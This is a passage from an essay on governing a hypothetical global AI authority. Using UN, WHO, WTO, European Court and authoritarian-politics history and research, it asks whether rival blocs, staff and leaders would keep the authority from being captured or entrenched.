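In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The US and European governments feared that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions. The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as snapback, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231.

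Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it adopted nothing, the old sanctions returned without a vote. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before their right to do so expired. On 19 September only four members supported a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also got four votes, with nine against. Both drafts needed nine votes to pass, so they would have failed even without the Western vetoes. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

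Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but the attempt failed because most other members said that it had stopped being a participant when it left the deal in 2018, and so was not entitled to start the procedure. An automatic rule removes the final vote, but somebody still has to decide whether its conditions have been met, and governments still have to carry out the result.

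The founders of a global AI authority could use the same device to remove one of its powers. Any founding member could object to the power, which would lapse after thirty days unless the members voted to keep it. The members would not need yearly renewal votes, and no supporter of the power could save it with a veto. A member might object repeatedly to win favours, as holdouts do at ordinary renewals, so the charter would need to limit how often each member could object.

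### When deadlock disables the referee

The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking new judges, which shows why it matters which part of an organisation would lapse if a member withheld consent. Three of the body's seven judges had to hear each appeal, and appointments needed consensus, so any of the more than 160 members could have done the same. The United States accused the judges of exceeding their powers. It also objected to letting them finish pending cases after their terms ended, a practice that would have softened the effect of the vacancies.

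The trade rules stayed in force, but a government that lost a case could now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body with no judges. Some members, including the European Union and China, set up a substitute appeal system among themselves. The United States, which caused the breakdown, did not join, so the substitute cannot bind it.

An AI authority would face the equivalent danger if its court or inspectorate needed regular appointments and its executive did not. A bloc that profited from the executive's power could disable the court by refusing to approve new judges, leaving the executive unchecked. When the North Korea panel ended, the sanctions likewise remained in place without their monitors. A charter could guard against this by suspending the executive's coercive powers whenever the court has too few judges to sit.

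### Would an AI authority behave like the Council?

The Council's power to coerce depends on member states. The UN Charter calls for states to place troops at the Council's disposal under standing agreements, but no state has ever signed one. The Council borrows soldiers for each mission, and national governments enforce its sanctions. A government that opposes a measure can try to vote it down and, if that fails, neglect to carry it out.

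A regulator that relied on governments to close data centres or seize chips would be in much the same position. Its factions could probably deny it new powers and weaken the ones it had, even if the charter made those hard to repeal. The Council's record supports the reply fairly well for such a body, as long as states can still refuse.

A multilateral project that owned decisive AI technology might not need that cooperation. When a Council mandate lapses, states bring their soldiers home and stop paying, but if the project's mandate lapsed, its staff and computers would still be in place. A permanent member of the Council can also defy a decision against it because it has its own army and economy, while a member of the project's board might no longer have the means to match the project. Its veto would then work only if the operators chose to respect it.

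One answer is that great powers would see this coming and insist on vetoes backed by real control. The history of nuclear weapons supports this answer. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and in June 1948 it vetoed a draft resolution on the UN Atomic Energy Commission's report, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library. The great powers later accepted an IAEA board on which nobody has a veto, but that agency cannot force them to do anything. The United States and China would probably demand vetoes in any AI authority that had the power to force them to act.

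This makes a body with sweeping powers and no vetoes unlikely to form by general agreement. It does less to stop a few allied governments from starting a project without their rivals. Governments outside the project would have no veto over it, and once the project had a decisive lead, an offer to join might not include one. Even for members, a veto would give little protection against broad powers that the founding charter had granted without an end date.

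The permanent members' position is also evidence against the reply. They disagree about most major wars, and for several months they have failed to agree on a Secretary-General, but they have "long been united in resisting changes" to the Council's structure, according to The Straits Times. Any one of them can block an amendment to the Charter, because Article 108 requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five. The one amendment to Article 27, which took effect in 1965 when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, raised the required number of votes from seven to nine and left the vetoes unchanged. The five have kept their privileges through eighty years of rivalry because each would lose by giving them up. The governments on the board of a dominant AI project would have the same shared interest in keeping their seats. States can still ignore the Council or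 leave the UN, which limits the value of the five members' privileges, but outsiders to the AI project might have no such escape.

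## Find out whom the staff serve

A board member's veto has little effect if the staff who run the authority can ignore it. It is much more effective if some of them would refuse an order the member had not approved, or would at least warn the member. Anyone judging a design therefore needs to know whom the staff answer to, on paper and in practice.

### What the UN Charter asks of officials

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff and must put efficiency, competence and integrity first, while also paying "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible.

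Dag Hammarskjöld, UN Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, traced these rules to the League of Nations in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). He recalled that the first plan for the League's staff had nine national secretaries, each with assistants from his own country, who would take turns serving the League's council. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, hired an international staff instead. In 1945, most UN members rejected a proposal that governments approve the UN's hiring of their own citizens, because it would have let governments put pressure on the Secretary-General. They also refused to elect his deputies separately, because the deputies would then have answered to whoever elected them.

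The founders thus created a single chain of command, with every official answering to the Secretary-General. This protects the staff from governments but removes a check that the reply relies on. If every official obeyed Article 100, no national bloc would have anyone on the staff to slow down a Secretary-General who exceeded his powers. Staff who stayed loyal to their home governments would run an authority badly, but one leader would find it harder to use them all for his own purposes.

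### Khrushchev's three secretaries-general

In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed giving the blocs representation within the executive itself. He was responding to the crisis in the Congo, which became independent from Belgium that June. Belgian troops intervened within days, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga seceded. In July the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give the Congolese government military help. The government then split into rival camps with different foreign backers, so almost anything the UN force did would help one of them. The force occupied the airfields and the radio station, and Khrushchev said this had paralysed the lawful government of Patrice Lumumba.

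Khrushchev told the General Assembly on 23 September that it should abolish the post of Secretary-General. He wanted to replace it with three officials, representing the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutral countries, according to the text of his speech in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The UN General Assembly's *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records him saying on 3 October that there were no saints on earth and that no one man could be impartial among three groups of states. He admitted that the West would never trust a communist in the post and asked why he should trust the West's candidate.

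He also asked who would command the international armed force that both sides expected to create if they ever agreed to disarm. If the Secretary-General commanded it, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience, and capitalists, communists and neutrals had different ideas of conscience. The founders of an AI authority with its own means of force would face the same question.

Khrushchev spoke differently about Hammarskjöld to different audiences. According to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, on 24 September that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld personally and that he was "far from being the worst possible candidate". Nine days later he told the Assembly that Hammarskjöld should resign. In *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1961), he blamed Hammarskjöld for failing to prevent Lumumba's murder.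 He was also preparing a letter to Asian and African governments about reorganising the UN.

Each of the three officials would have had a veto, according to the press report *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*. The Soviet Union could already veto a resolution in the Council, but had little control over how the Secretary-General carried out a resolution once it passed. Under the new plan, its official could have vetoed even the movement of a single battalion.

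Khrushchev expected critics to say that this would paralyse the UN. He answered that the three would have to find wise decisions that took account of every group, and that the UN could not enforce one-sided decisions anyway. But even rare objections could stop a long operation. If each official independently accepted 95 percent of routine decisions, all three would accept about 86 percent. An operation that needed all three to approve twenty such decisions would have about a 5 percent chance of going ahead.

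Hammarskjöld answered that afternoon. In *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov* (1960), he argued that a weak executive could not protect the many members that needed the UN, and that the great powers were not among them. He refused to resign because the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not accept one person as his successor.

Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, leaving the two sides deadlocked. The Soviet Union could veto any new Secretary-General, and the Western powers could veto the Charter amendment needed for a three-man executive. *U Thant*, a United Nations history of the period, reports that the Soviet foreign minister said he would not insist on the three-man plan if the new Secretary-General came from outside the West. That made Burma's ambassador, U Thant, a suitable candidate, even though he had attacked the plan as a device to weaken the UN.

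Moscow next asked for three deputies whom the Secretary-General would have to consult on every issue. TIME called compulsory consultation "a vestigial veto", and the United States rejected it. In the end Thant promised only to take advice from people he chose himself. The General Assembly appointed him unanimously on 3 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *1046th Plenary Meeting* (1961). He named eight "principal advisers", including an American and a Russian, and met them about once a month, but let the meetings lapse within a year.

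The UN kept its single chain of command, mainly because the smaller states wanted an executive that worked. A global AI authority could adopt a narrower version of Khrushchev's plan, in which one official directs routine inspections but any use of force needs the signatures of several officials appointed by different blocs. Its charter would also have to specify what a force already in the field should do while those officials disagreed, because otherwise the last order they had all signed might stay in effect indefinitely.

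### Who gets the senior posts

Governments that failed to win a formal share of the UN executive hold some of its senior posts informally. By custom, a French national leads the peacekeeping department, an American the political department, a Russian the counter-terrorism office and a Briton the humanitarian office, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). The UN Charter does not reserve these posts for any country.

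The UN's yearbooks show the pattern over sixty years. Each lists the holders of the 80 or so most senior posts in the Secretariat, which had about 43,000 staff by the early 2010s. A simple measure of a country's advantage is its share of these posts divided by its share of the world's population. Between 1947 and 2007, the countries with the highest ratios were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden held 4.3 percent of the posts with about 0.1 percent of the world's population, while China held about 1 percent of the posts with roughly a fifth of the population.

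Differences in UN dues, which closely follow the size of a country's economy, account for about 70 percent of the variation in countries' shares of senior posts, while differences in population account for about 11 percent. Diplomatic effort, measured by a country's share of the world's embassies, also mattered. When that share rose by one percentage point, the country's share of senior posts tended to rise by 0.6 or 0.7 points, even after allowing for its wealth and military spending.

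The founding group kept its hold on the posts for decades. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell from 18 to 13 percent of the world's population between 1965 and 2005, but their share of the posts rose from 41 to 45 percent, even as dozens of new states joined the UN. If an AI authority followed the same course, the founders' citizens would still be running many of its departments half a century later.

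The American share of posts did fall, from over 30 percent in the first years, and countries that had been US allies in 1950 took up most of the lost posts. This helped Washington less than it might have expected, because the allies' politics changed while they held the posts. Weighting each country's posts by how often it voted with the United States in the General Assembly shows that, from about 1981, the average senior official came from a country that usually voted the other way. This gives the reply some support, since a government that fills a secretariat with its friends' citizens cannot count on them for decades.

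All these figures end in 2007, and nationality is an imperfect guide to an official's loyalty. Nordic officials, for example, may have won so many posts because other governments trusted them to be fair. But there is evidence that nationality affects what happens inside the organisation. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, countries gained staff in an agency when one of their citizens led it. In 1985 a US Senate committee, which was not a neutral source, claimed that a quarter of the Soviet officials in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. In the late 1990s the press reported that American intelligence had used the equipment of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to intercept Iraqi military communications. AI inspectors would see trade secrets and perhaps model weights, so governments would have at least as much reason to recruit them.

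In 35 UN bodies, the mix of nationalities among the staff as a whole moved closer to that of the world's population between 1997 and 2015. Since then, a shortage of money has become the bigger influence on who stays. For 2026, the Secretary-General proposed cutting the regular budget by about 15 percent and the posts it pays for by nearly a fifth. The General Assembly approved a budget of about $3.45 billion, roughly 7 percent less than in 2025. The World Health Organization (WHO) announced in November 2025 that it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026, after its largest contributor, the United States, decided to leave.

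The cuts probably have opposing effects on how much UN staff depend on governments. UN staff rules generally protect people with continuing appointments before people on fixed terms, so the officials who remain may depend less on a government for their next job. But a poorer organisation relies more on staff whom governments lend and on projects that donors choose. Reorganisation is also difficult because it can cost governments their influence over appointments. A memo that leaked in May 2025 suggested merging dozens of UN bodies into four main departments. If the political and peacekeeping departments became one, either the United States or France would lose a post it usually fills.

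### Regional offices that headquarters could not absorb

Departments and regional offices can obstruct a leader whatever the nationality of their staff, because each has its own budget, contacts and view of the work. The UN's development agencies had multiplied so much that Robert Jackson, in a 1969 review for the UN Development Programme, compared the system to a "prehistoric monster" and complained that it had no central brain. He found that officials and member states resisted change, according to the United Nations history.

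WHO has taken this kind of division further than any other large UN agency. When governments drafted its constitution in 1946, the American republics already had their own health bureau, founded in 1902, and did not want a new headquarters to absorb it. The compromise gave WHO regional committees of member states, each with its own office. WHO's Executive Board formally appoints each regional director, but only in agreement with the region's governments. The American bureau became WHO's office for the Americas but remained a separate legal entity with its own dues.

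The political scientist Tine Hanrieder argues in *The Path-Dependent Design of International Organizations* (2015) that regional autonomy in the WHO began as a concession in the founding bargain and then created its own defenders. A regional director had good reason to look after the health ministries that chose him, so the ministries benefited from keeping that right. Reformers who wanted to strengthen headquarters needed the support of the governments that benefited from its weakness. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became Director-General in 1998, campaigned for "One WHO", but the regions kept their elected directors.

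The 2014 Ebola epidemic showed how local offices can obstruct an international organisation's work. That October, the Associated Press obtained an internal WHO document that described the heads of the organisation's country offices in Africa as "politically motivated appointments" made by the regional director, who did not answer to the Director-General. According to the document, officials in Guinea failed to help an expert team get visas while the disease spread.

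WHO seems to be the reply's best example. No Director-General has taken control of the organisation, and the regional offices are a large part of the reason. But the regions' autonomy has itself become entrenched. Critics have blamed it for serious failures, yet nobody has been able to abolish it in more than seventy years. A two-thirds majority could in principle amend the constitution to end it, but too many governments would lose influence.

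Dividing an organisation also doesn't guarantee that power changes hands within its parts. Alfred Quenum ran the World Health Organization's African office from 1965 until 1984. An AI authority with six autonomous regional offices might avoid a single permanent ruler but end up with several, each in secure control of one region. That would be less dangerous for the world as a whole, although people living under one of those rulers might be no better off.

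### How disagreement among members frees the staff

Contrary to the reply, quarrels among the members may hinder their control over the authority without hindering the authority itself.

Economists and political scientists study this problem with principal-agent theory. A principal is a person or body whose instructions an agent is meant to follow. The agent usually knows more about the work and may want something different, so the principal tries to keep control through appointments, budgets, inspection and the threat of dismissal. An international secretariat has many principals, who often have to agree before using any of these tools.

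Suppose again that the three blocs want safety rules of strictness 2, 5 and 8, and that the staff decide how strictly to apply a vague rule. If it takes all three blocs to overrule the staff, any choice from 2 to 8 will stand, just as any existing rule in that range did. If two blocs are enough, only 5 will stand, because the blocs at 5 and 8 would overrule anything laxer and the blocs at 2 and 5 would overrule anything stricter.

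If the outer blocs settle some of their differences and move to 4 and 6, the unanimity rule lets the staff choose only between 4 and 6. So the disagreement that stops the members from passing new rules also gives their officials more room to act. The default matters here too, because if the staff's interpretation lapsed after a year unless all the blocs confirmed it, disagreement would end it.

In the lecture, Hammarskjöld described this mechanism from his own experience. He said the Council and the Assembly often gave him mandates that expressed "the bare minimum of agreement". When a specific dispute arose, members could see that no solution would win enough votes, so they left it to him. He thought he was then obliged to keep carrying out the resolution, guided by the Charter, legal precedent and committees of the governments most concerned. This was a principled answer, but it meant that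 the blocs' deadlock over the Congo gave more weight to one official's judgment.

His successor, Thant, went further. With the Council deadlocked for long periods, he sent a peacekeeping operation to Yemen and got authorisation only afterwards, according to the United Nations history. He later wrote that a Secretary-General could sometimes act without guidance from the UN's main deliberative bodies.

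The European Court of Justice is the clearest case of an agent that its principals could not easily correct. Governments set it up in the 1950s, largely to keep the Community's executive within its powers. In 1963 the judges ruled that European law gave individuals rights that national courts had to protect, although all three governments that submitted arguments had opposed this. A year later the judges ruled that European law took priority over national law. The treaty did not state either principle.

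In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), the American political scientist Karen Alter asked why the governments let this happen. Part of her answer is that they could reverse the Court's reading of the treaty only by amending it, which needed every government's consent, so a single government that liked a ruling could protect it by refusing. This is the joint-decision trap again, but here it benefited judges. She also argues that politicians cared about the next election and the cost of the case in front of them, while the judges could announce a broad principle in a case where little money was at stake and apply it years later. By then national judges were applying the principle too, so a government that wanted to defy the European Court had to defy its own courts as well.

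Governments could still act against the Court when they agreed. A 1990 ruling on equal treatment in pensions threatened employers with enormous backdated claims, so the governments attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty to limit those claims. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla (2008) found that the Court was less likely to rule against a government when other governments filed arguments on its side, which suggests that the judges considered how governments might resist. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell disputed the 2008 study's evidence that the judges feared being overruled. Either way, the Court gained much authority that its founders had not meant to give it, and no government has since taken back the central part of that authority.

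Principal-agent theory describes little of what staff want beyond more freedom or a bigger budget. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), argue that officials develop their own aims from their training, their rules and their habits of classifying problems. Members then come to depend on the officials' description of the world. For example, the UN's refugee agency began by protecting people in exile, but its staff came to regard sending refugees home as the best solution, and sometimes promoted returns that the refugees feared.

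Officials can have such aims without wanting power. In January 1994 the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, reported a plan to kill Tutsis and asked to seize hidden weapons. The peacekeeping department in New York told him not to. Barnett and Finnemore's later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), attributes the Secretariat's caution largely to its belief in neutrality and consent, which had grown stronger after a damaging failure in Somalia. The officials used their freedom to do less than they could have, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the genocide that followed.

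None of these staffs came to rule their organization's members. The UN had to borrow soldiers, and the European Court needed national judges and governments to carry out its decisions, so the staffs had much more freedom to interpret the rules than to enforce them. The counter-argument is still a serious problem for the reply, because it shows that an authority can consistently follow its staff's will even when its blocs disagree. If those staff also operated the world's most capable AI, the members' quarrels might be the main reason the staff stayed in charge.

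### Signs that the staff have become a power of their own

Obstructive staff delay or weaken orders, while staff who have become an independent power act without orders and continue after the members object. Both may look like insubordination to the members, so anyone trying to tell them apart should ask who controls four things that any staff need.

The first thing to check is who appoints the staff. If several blocs each fill offices that an operation needs, a leader will find it hard to use the authority against any of those blocs. Staff on loan from governments have a similar effect, because their governments can recall them. Hammarskjöld warned that a secretariat with more than about a third of its staff on short loans would struggle to serve only the organisation, but an AI authority might accept some of that inefficiency to keep this check. The warning sign is a staff that chooses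 its own successors. If senior officials draw up the only shortlist and the board merely approves it, the members have lost this control, whatever rules the charter contains.

The second is money. The Congo operation cost $66 million in its first six months, when the Secretariat's whole annual budget was under $70 million. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay their shares, but the operation continued. With the Assembly's approval, Thant sold about $155 million of UN bonds, and UN troops went on to end Katanga's secession. But he still depended on governments choosing to buy the bonds, and at the end of his tenure he complained that the UN was practically bankrupt. An AI project that sold its services to the public could escape this dependence entirely. To prevent that, its charter could require it to pay all its income to the member states, which would then vote it a budget.

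Dismissal is harder to get right, because a staff that any one government can dismiss will serve that government. When the United States investigated the loyalty of Americans at the UN in the early 1950s, the Secretary-General held that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion would amount to taking instructions from it. At the other extreme, a judge of the European Court can lose his post only if all the other judges and the Court's legal advisers agree. That much protection makes sense for a court that has no troops, but it would be reckless to give it to people who control an AI system capable of overpowering states. WHO lies in between. In 2023 it dismissed its regional director for the Western Pacific, Takeshi Kasai, after staff had accused him of racist and abusive behaviour, in a process that took more than a year and involved both the Executive Board and the governments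 of the region. An authority's members should be able to suspend a senior official much faster, by a vote that no single bloc can veto.

Finally, a judge should ask how the members would find out that something was wrong. The Security Council learned little of Dallaire's warning because the Secretariat handled his cables. If the board of an AI authority sees only the reports that the staff write for it, the other controls are little use, because members cannot cut the budget of a programme they have never heard of. Each bloc therefore needs its own technical people with direct access to the computers and records, and the staff should have no power to refuse them entry.

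## Ask whether rival leaders check each other or one of them wins

Appointments, dismissals, money and information are safest when different people control them. An ambitious head of a global AI authority would try to put his own followers in charge of all four. The argument that factions would keep the authority from becoming permanent then depends on rivals who have their own followers and want his job. It also depends on time, because leaders die, heirs quarrel, and allies who feel cheated change sides.

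A personal faction, built by one leader handing out posts, breaks up more easily than a national bloc or a department. The French government will still want a seat on the board in fifty years, and a regional office carries on after its director retires, but a personal faction has little to hold it together once its leader is gone. It is less clear that several such factions will keep checking one another while their leaders are still there.

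### What succession changed in Moscow and Beijing

The American economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession changed Soviet and Chinese communism. He makes the case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and began moderate reforms, but he lost control of them and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976, effectively privatised farming and moved towards a market economy.

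Caplan argues that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He is responding to the common Western view that these systems changed because they had failed. The new leaders could have kept sacrificing lives and wealth, but they were unwilling to. In a later blog post, Caplan (2010) wrote that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

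Caplan thinks the new leaders had doubts mainly because freer countries existed. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior party officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could shut out the world, as Albania and North Korea did, but it then fell behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no freer country for its officials to envy and no rival to keep up with. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the most dangerous political development, though he does not think the worst outcome is likely. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

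This weakens the reply. A global authority would still have successions, and the heirs might still fight, but the winner would have less reason to change course.

Caplan admits that the evidence is thin, though, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Fear of another Stalin could also explain the change after 1953. Stalin's heirs had all lived in fear of him, and none wanted a colleague to acquire the same power. Within four months of his death they arrested Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, and later had him shot. When Khrushchev defeated three senior rivals in 1957, he sent them to minor posts and let them live. Fear of another Stalin didn't depend on living standards in the West, so it could restrain the heirs of a world ruler too.

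A reader's comment in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a post on Caplan's blog, offers a third explanation. A ruthless ruler eliminates anyone ruthless enough to challenge him, so his successors are milder. But North Korea has passed from father to son twice without softening much, and the comment suggests that a dynasty can select an heir as brutal as the founder. The head of an AI authority might also select an equally brutal heir if he were allowed to groom his own successor.

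### Four more years

Bryan Caplan and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg disagree about how much longer dictators would rule if nobody aged. Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an unageing Stalin would have an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia. Sandberg, the podcast's next guest, had fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders to separate the effect of age from the other risks of losing power. He estimated that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without ageing. *AGI and Lock-in* cites this estimate as awaiting publication.

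Sandberg put the average without this change at about 12 years. If the risk were the same every year, an average of 12 years would mean a risk of about 8.3 percent a year, and an average of 16 years would mean 6.25 percent. Ageing would then account for only a quarter of the risk. According to Sandberg, most of the rest comes from the people around the dictator. In reality, the risk starts high, falls as the ruler gets rid of his competitors, and slowly rises again as he grows old.

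An average gain of four years in tenure could mean that 100 rulers each gained four years, or that 98 gained nothing and two gained 200 years each. The difference matters because a world authority needs only one ruler with a very long tenure to become permanent. No ruler has ever stopped ageing, so we cannot tell from past tenures which case is closer to the truth.

The past may also be a poor guide because dictators are getting older. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders' average age has stayed at about 55. Dictators may be living longer, taking office later or getting better at avoiding removal. If the last is true, ageing now ends a larger share of dictatorships than it used to.

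### Who removes a dictator

The best figures on what else ends a dictator's rule come from the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. He identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
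| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He gave way to public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out rulers who died naturally, lost an election or handed power to an heir under the regime's own rules, so insiders account for a smaller share of all departures. Even so, the figures support the reply that a ruler has more to fear from insiders than from crowds or foreign armies.

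But removing a ruler may leave the same group in charge. Frantz and Ezrow (2011) describe in *The Politics of Dictatorship* how Argentina's military junta removed President Roberto Viola in 1981. Another general replaced him, and the armed forces gave up power only after losing the Falklands War. In Mexico the president changed every six years, yet one party held the office from 1929 to 2000. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that party regimes outlast military ones because a party makes the ruler's promises to share power more believable. An ambitious official can wait if he trusts that his turn will come.

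A global AI authority could become entrenched in the same way, under a group whose members took turns leading it. Regular changes of leader therefore don't prove that an authority is still open if no one outside the ruling group has ever won.

### When allies can no longer rebel

In what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, which limits how much of their power he can take. In an established autocracy, he has taken so much that the threat is no longer credible. An established ruler usually loses power for reasons unrelated to his allies. Stalin had a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

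The distinction helps reconcile Caplan with Sandberg. Sandberg's average covers all authoritarian rulers, many of whom could still lose power to their allies. Caplan was writing about Stalin and Mao in their last decades, when their allies could no longer remove them. If a global AI authority had decisive technology, its head would have little to fear from an uprising or an invasion. Once he had defeated his allies, his own ageing might be the only limit on his rule.

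Most rulers never get that far. Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* models a ruler who gains power at his allies' expense and allies who threaten a coup to deter him. No court can enforce their original bargain. The allies put up with small losses because a rebellion may fail and its leaders may be killed. Some also hope to get the posts of colleagues who fall. If the ruler succeeds in taking power from his allies several times, those who remain may be too weak to stop him.

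Suppose a new leader has to win four such rounds, taking control of appointments, then the budget, then the security staff, and finally the rule that limits his term. In each round, his allies have a 70 percent chance of removing him. He has a 0.8 percent chance of winning all four (0.3 to the power of 4). If the authority gets a new leader every five years, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least one of the twenty leaders in a century succeeds.

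Each victory probably makes the next one easier. If, to use invented numbers, a leader's chances in the four rounds are 30, 45, 60 and 75 percent, a single leader wins all four about 6 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of twenty leaders does is about 71 percent. Rivals can therefore defeat 19 of 20 would-be autocrats and still lose to the remaining one.

The decline in hazard that Sandberg describes fits this model, but it could have a different cause. In another model, by Gallego and Pitchik (2003), coups become less likely the longer a dictator has ruled because they have already removed the less talented dictators. A long tenure alone is therefore weak evidence that a dictator's allies have lost the means to rebel.

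Committees with fixed members and regular meetings help a ruler's allies see when he has taken something that was not his. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions restrain a ruler only as long as his allies could credibly rebel. A charter that requires monthly board meetings will make a power grab visible, but somebody must still be able to respond to it.

Outside enemies can also give a ruler a reason to share power with rivals. Paine calculates that groups with positions of power in the central government are 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. A ruler therefore has a good reason to exclude rivals, unless doing so would leave him too weak against outsiders. The head of an authority that already dominated the world would face few outside threats, and so would have less reason to include his rivals.

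### Why small coalitions are more loyal

No dictator rules alone, as Escribà-Folch points out, and his supporters expect a reward. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why the number of supporters matters. A leader's winning coalition is the group of supporters he needs to stay in power, and the selectorate is everyone who could join it.

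If an authority has 100 eligible officials and 100 units of money and privilege to share, a leader who needs 10 supporters can give each of them up to 10 units, while one who needs 50 can give each up to 2.

Now suppose a supporter defects to a challenger, who wins and then picks a new coalition of the same size at random. With a coalition of 10, the defector has a 10 percent chance of a place worth 10 units. With a coalition of 50, he has a 50 percent chance of a place worth 2. On average, he gets 1 unit either way, but he gives up 10 units by leaving the small coalition and only 2 by leaving the large one.

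The small coalition is also cheaper to keep. The leader has to pay each supporter only a little more than the 1 unit the supporter could expect elsewhere, so 10 supporters cost just over 10 units and 50 cost just over 50. A leader who needs only 10 supporters can keep nearly 90 units for himself or save them to outbid a challenger.

The number of eligible people matters as well, as the last two rows of this table show.

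| Eligible people | Supporters needed | Most a loyal supporter can get | What a defector can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |

A would-be autocrat who needs the support of 10 governments on a board of 12 has a weak hold over them, because any government that defects will probably have a place in the next coalition too. He has a much stronger hold over a staff of 1,000 who know he can replace any of them. So a leader who wants to escape his board's control has a reason to shift decisions to officials he has appointed himself.

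The example is simplified. It treats supporters as equals, although one general may matter more than fifty clerks. It ignores supporters' beliefs about policy. It also ignores the punishment for failed plots, which would make defection even less attractive. A challenger may also have friends who trust his promises, and if ten of them are sure of a place in his coalition, each can expect 10 units after a coup and loses nothing by defecting. A leader with a minimal coalition of 10 needs every member, so each has some power over him until he finds a replacement.

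The evidence for the full theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of its statistical results disappear when properly adjusted for how democratic each country is. The narrower point about loyalty does not depend on those results, but it holds only if defectors are unsure of their reward.

### From collective leadership to one man

When the Bolshevik party made Stalin its general secretary in April 1922, he was one of several leaders and far from the most famous. His office, the party secretariat, assigned officials to posts throughout the country. Those officials influenced which delegates went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the party's leaders, including the general secretary. Through this loop, which the historian Robert Daniels called a "circular flow of power", Stalin helped place the people who would later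 vote on his own position.

In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and urged his colleagues to find a way to remove him from his post. They kept him, largely because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev were more afraid of Leon Trotsky. Stalin joined them against Trotsky, then joined Nikolai Bukharin against all three, and turned on Bukharin in 1928. By the end of 1929 he had no serious rival.

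The factions disagreed about farming, industry and foreign revolution, but each treated Stalin as a useful ally against another, and none could take appointments out of his hands. In 1925 an observer could still reasonably have thought the party too divided for one-man rule. All four men had died violently by 1940. Loyal supporters were not safe either. Khrushchev later said that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 were arrested and shot.

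Historians disagree about how much Stalin owed to the secretariat's files. James Harris, in *Stalin as General Secretary* (2005), argues that the office was too overworked to fill provincial posts with loyalists it had picked. He says local party secretaries backed Stalin because he protected them from challengers in their own regions. On this account Stalin still relied on patronage, but many of his supporters were people he had protected rather than chosen. The head of an AI authority could likewise win over officials someone else had appointed, by protecting them from challengers.

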